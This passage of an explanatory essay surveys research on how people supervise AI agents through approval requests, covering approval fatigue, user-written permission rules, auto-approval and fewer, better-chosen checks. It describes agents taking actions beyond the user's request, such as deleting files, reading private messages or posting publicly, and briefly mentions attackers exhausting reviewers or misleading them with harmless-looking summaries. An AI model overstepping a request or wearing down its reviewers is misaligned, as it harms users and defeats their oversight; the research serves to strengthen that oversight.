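If 93% of the requests deserved approval, a careful user would accept 93% of them, so the rate alone doesn't show that anyone was careless. It does show why predicting users' answers is risky here. A system that predicted the most likely answer from this rate alone would approve everything. It would match users' answers 93% of the time but miss all seven refusals in every 100 requests.

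Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how users' checking changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

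Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but not every interruption is a check on the agent's work. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 5% changed the requirements. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. These figures don't measure how many serious mistakes people caught.

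Claude also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%) and to seek approval (11%). Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask needlessly or at the wrong moments.

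These are a developer's data about its own product, and they end in early 2026. Claude classified the conversations, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them. The users were mostly programmers, who can often undo a mistake.

To measure how well people catch requests they should refuse, researchers have to know which requests those are. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action individually approved 94% of the required actions, but also 40% of those that went beyond the request.

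Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved more of the actions they hadn't requested than people who had no rules.

| Action outside the task | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
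|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 48% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 67% |

Overall, the people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who approved each action. The table's two columns aren't quite comparable, because people who chose "never" blocked the action in advance and don't appear in the second column. Perhaps people trusted a request more when their own rule had produced it, but the experiment didn't test why.

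Approving one of these actions wasn't necessarily a lapse, either, since many people would be glad if an assistant phoned the airport. Yan's result is a warning, but it comes from people who had no real money or messages at stake, in a session that took about 11 minutes. It doesn't measure complacency after months of use.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. The programmers said that how closely they checked the agent's work depended on how much they trusted it, the importance of the task, the possible consequences and how much time they had. The team advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may reflect fatigue. A system that learns to predict approvals from a tired user will keep predicting a tired user's answers after she has rested.

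*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some people turn on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request left out information the user needed. Some reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval is harmless.

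### Fewer and better-chosen checks

If attention is limited, designers have to decide where users should direct it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that asks a person about five actions with one that asks about hundreds. By the three-hundredth request, the reviewer is likely to approve a malicious action that a reviewer asked about only five would have read carefully. The paper modeled this effect but didn't test it on people.

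Suppose an agent takes 300 actions, three of them harmful. If it asks the user about all 300, she gets tired and catches only 20% of the harmful ones, or 0.6 on average. If it asks only about the five that look riskiest, and two of those are harmful, she catches 90% of them, or 1.8 on average. At these rates, the shorter list is better as long as it includes more than about 0.67 harmful actions on average. If the selection is poor and misses all three, she can't stop any of them.

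In Yan's experiment, a third group saw something like the shorter list. A language model approved eight safe actions itself and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. People in this group blocked 54% of those seven, no better than the 60% blocked by people who saw all 18 requests. Filtering out safe requests didn't by itself make people more careful, though 18 requests are too few to show much benefit from reducing fatigue.

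The content of requests to the user may matter as much as their number. Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer which actions have serious consequences and which are reversible. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, so that refusing one command doesn't lead the agent to try a similar one. They cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred checks during a task to a single check at the end, when more of the work may need redoing.

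*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms that already give users more options than "approve" and "reject". Amazon's, for instance, can hand an action back to the user so she can change its details or add information. Other methods include reviewing the plan first, having the agent report its uncertainty, and flagging irreversible actions. But the document also cites work at Google DeepMind on attackers who might deliberately exhaust reviewers or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

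Asking only about irreversible actions could save users a lot of attention. About 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible in Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models. Claude made that estimate from a limited view of each system, and some actions may be reversible only if somebody notices them in time.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose slowing people down at important points, rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue, and having them keep practicing the work that the agent has taken over. A hospital or a bank could organize this, but someone booking a vacation alone has no other reviewer to rotate with. Designers could also plant a few harmless test requests that a careful user should refuse. The share a user refuses would measure her attention directly, unlike her approval rate, but each test would give her one more request to read.

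Claude Code's auto mode has another model decide most approvals. It is meant mainly for people who had already turned approval requests off, and for them it adds an imperfect automatic check where there was none. Someone who still reads each request would be replacing her own judgment with the model's. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.
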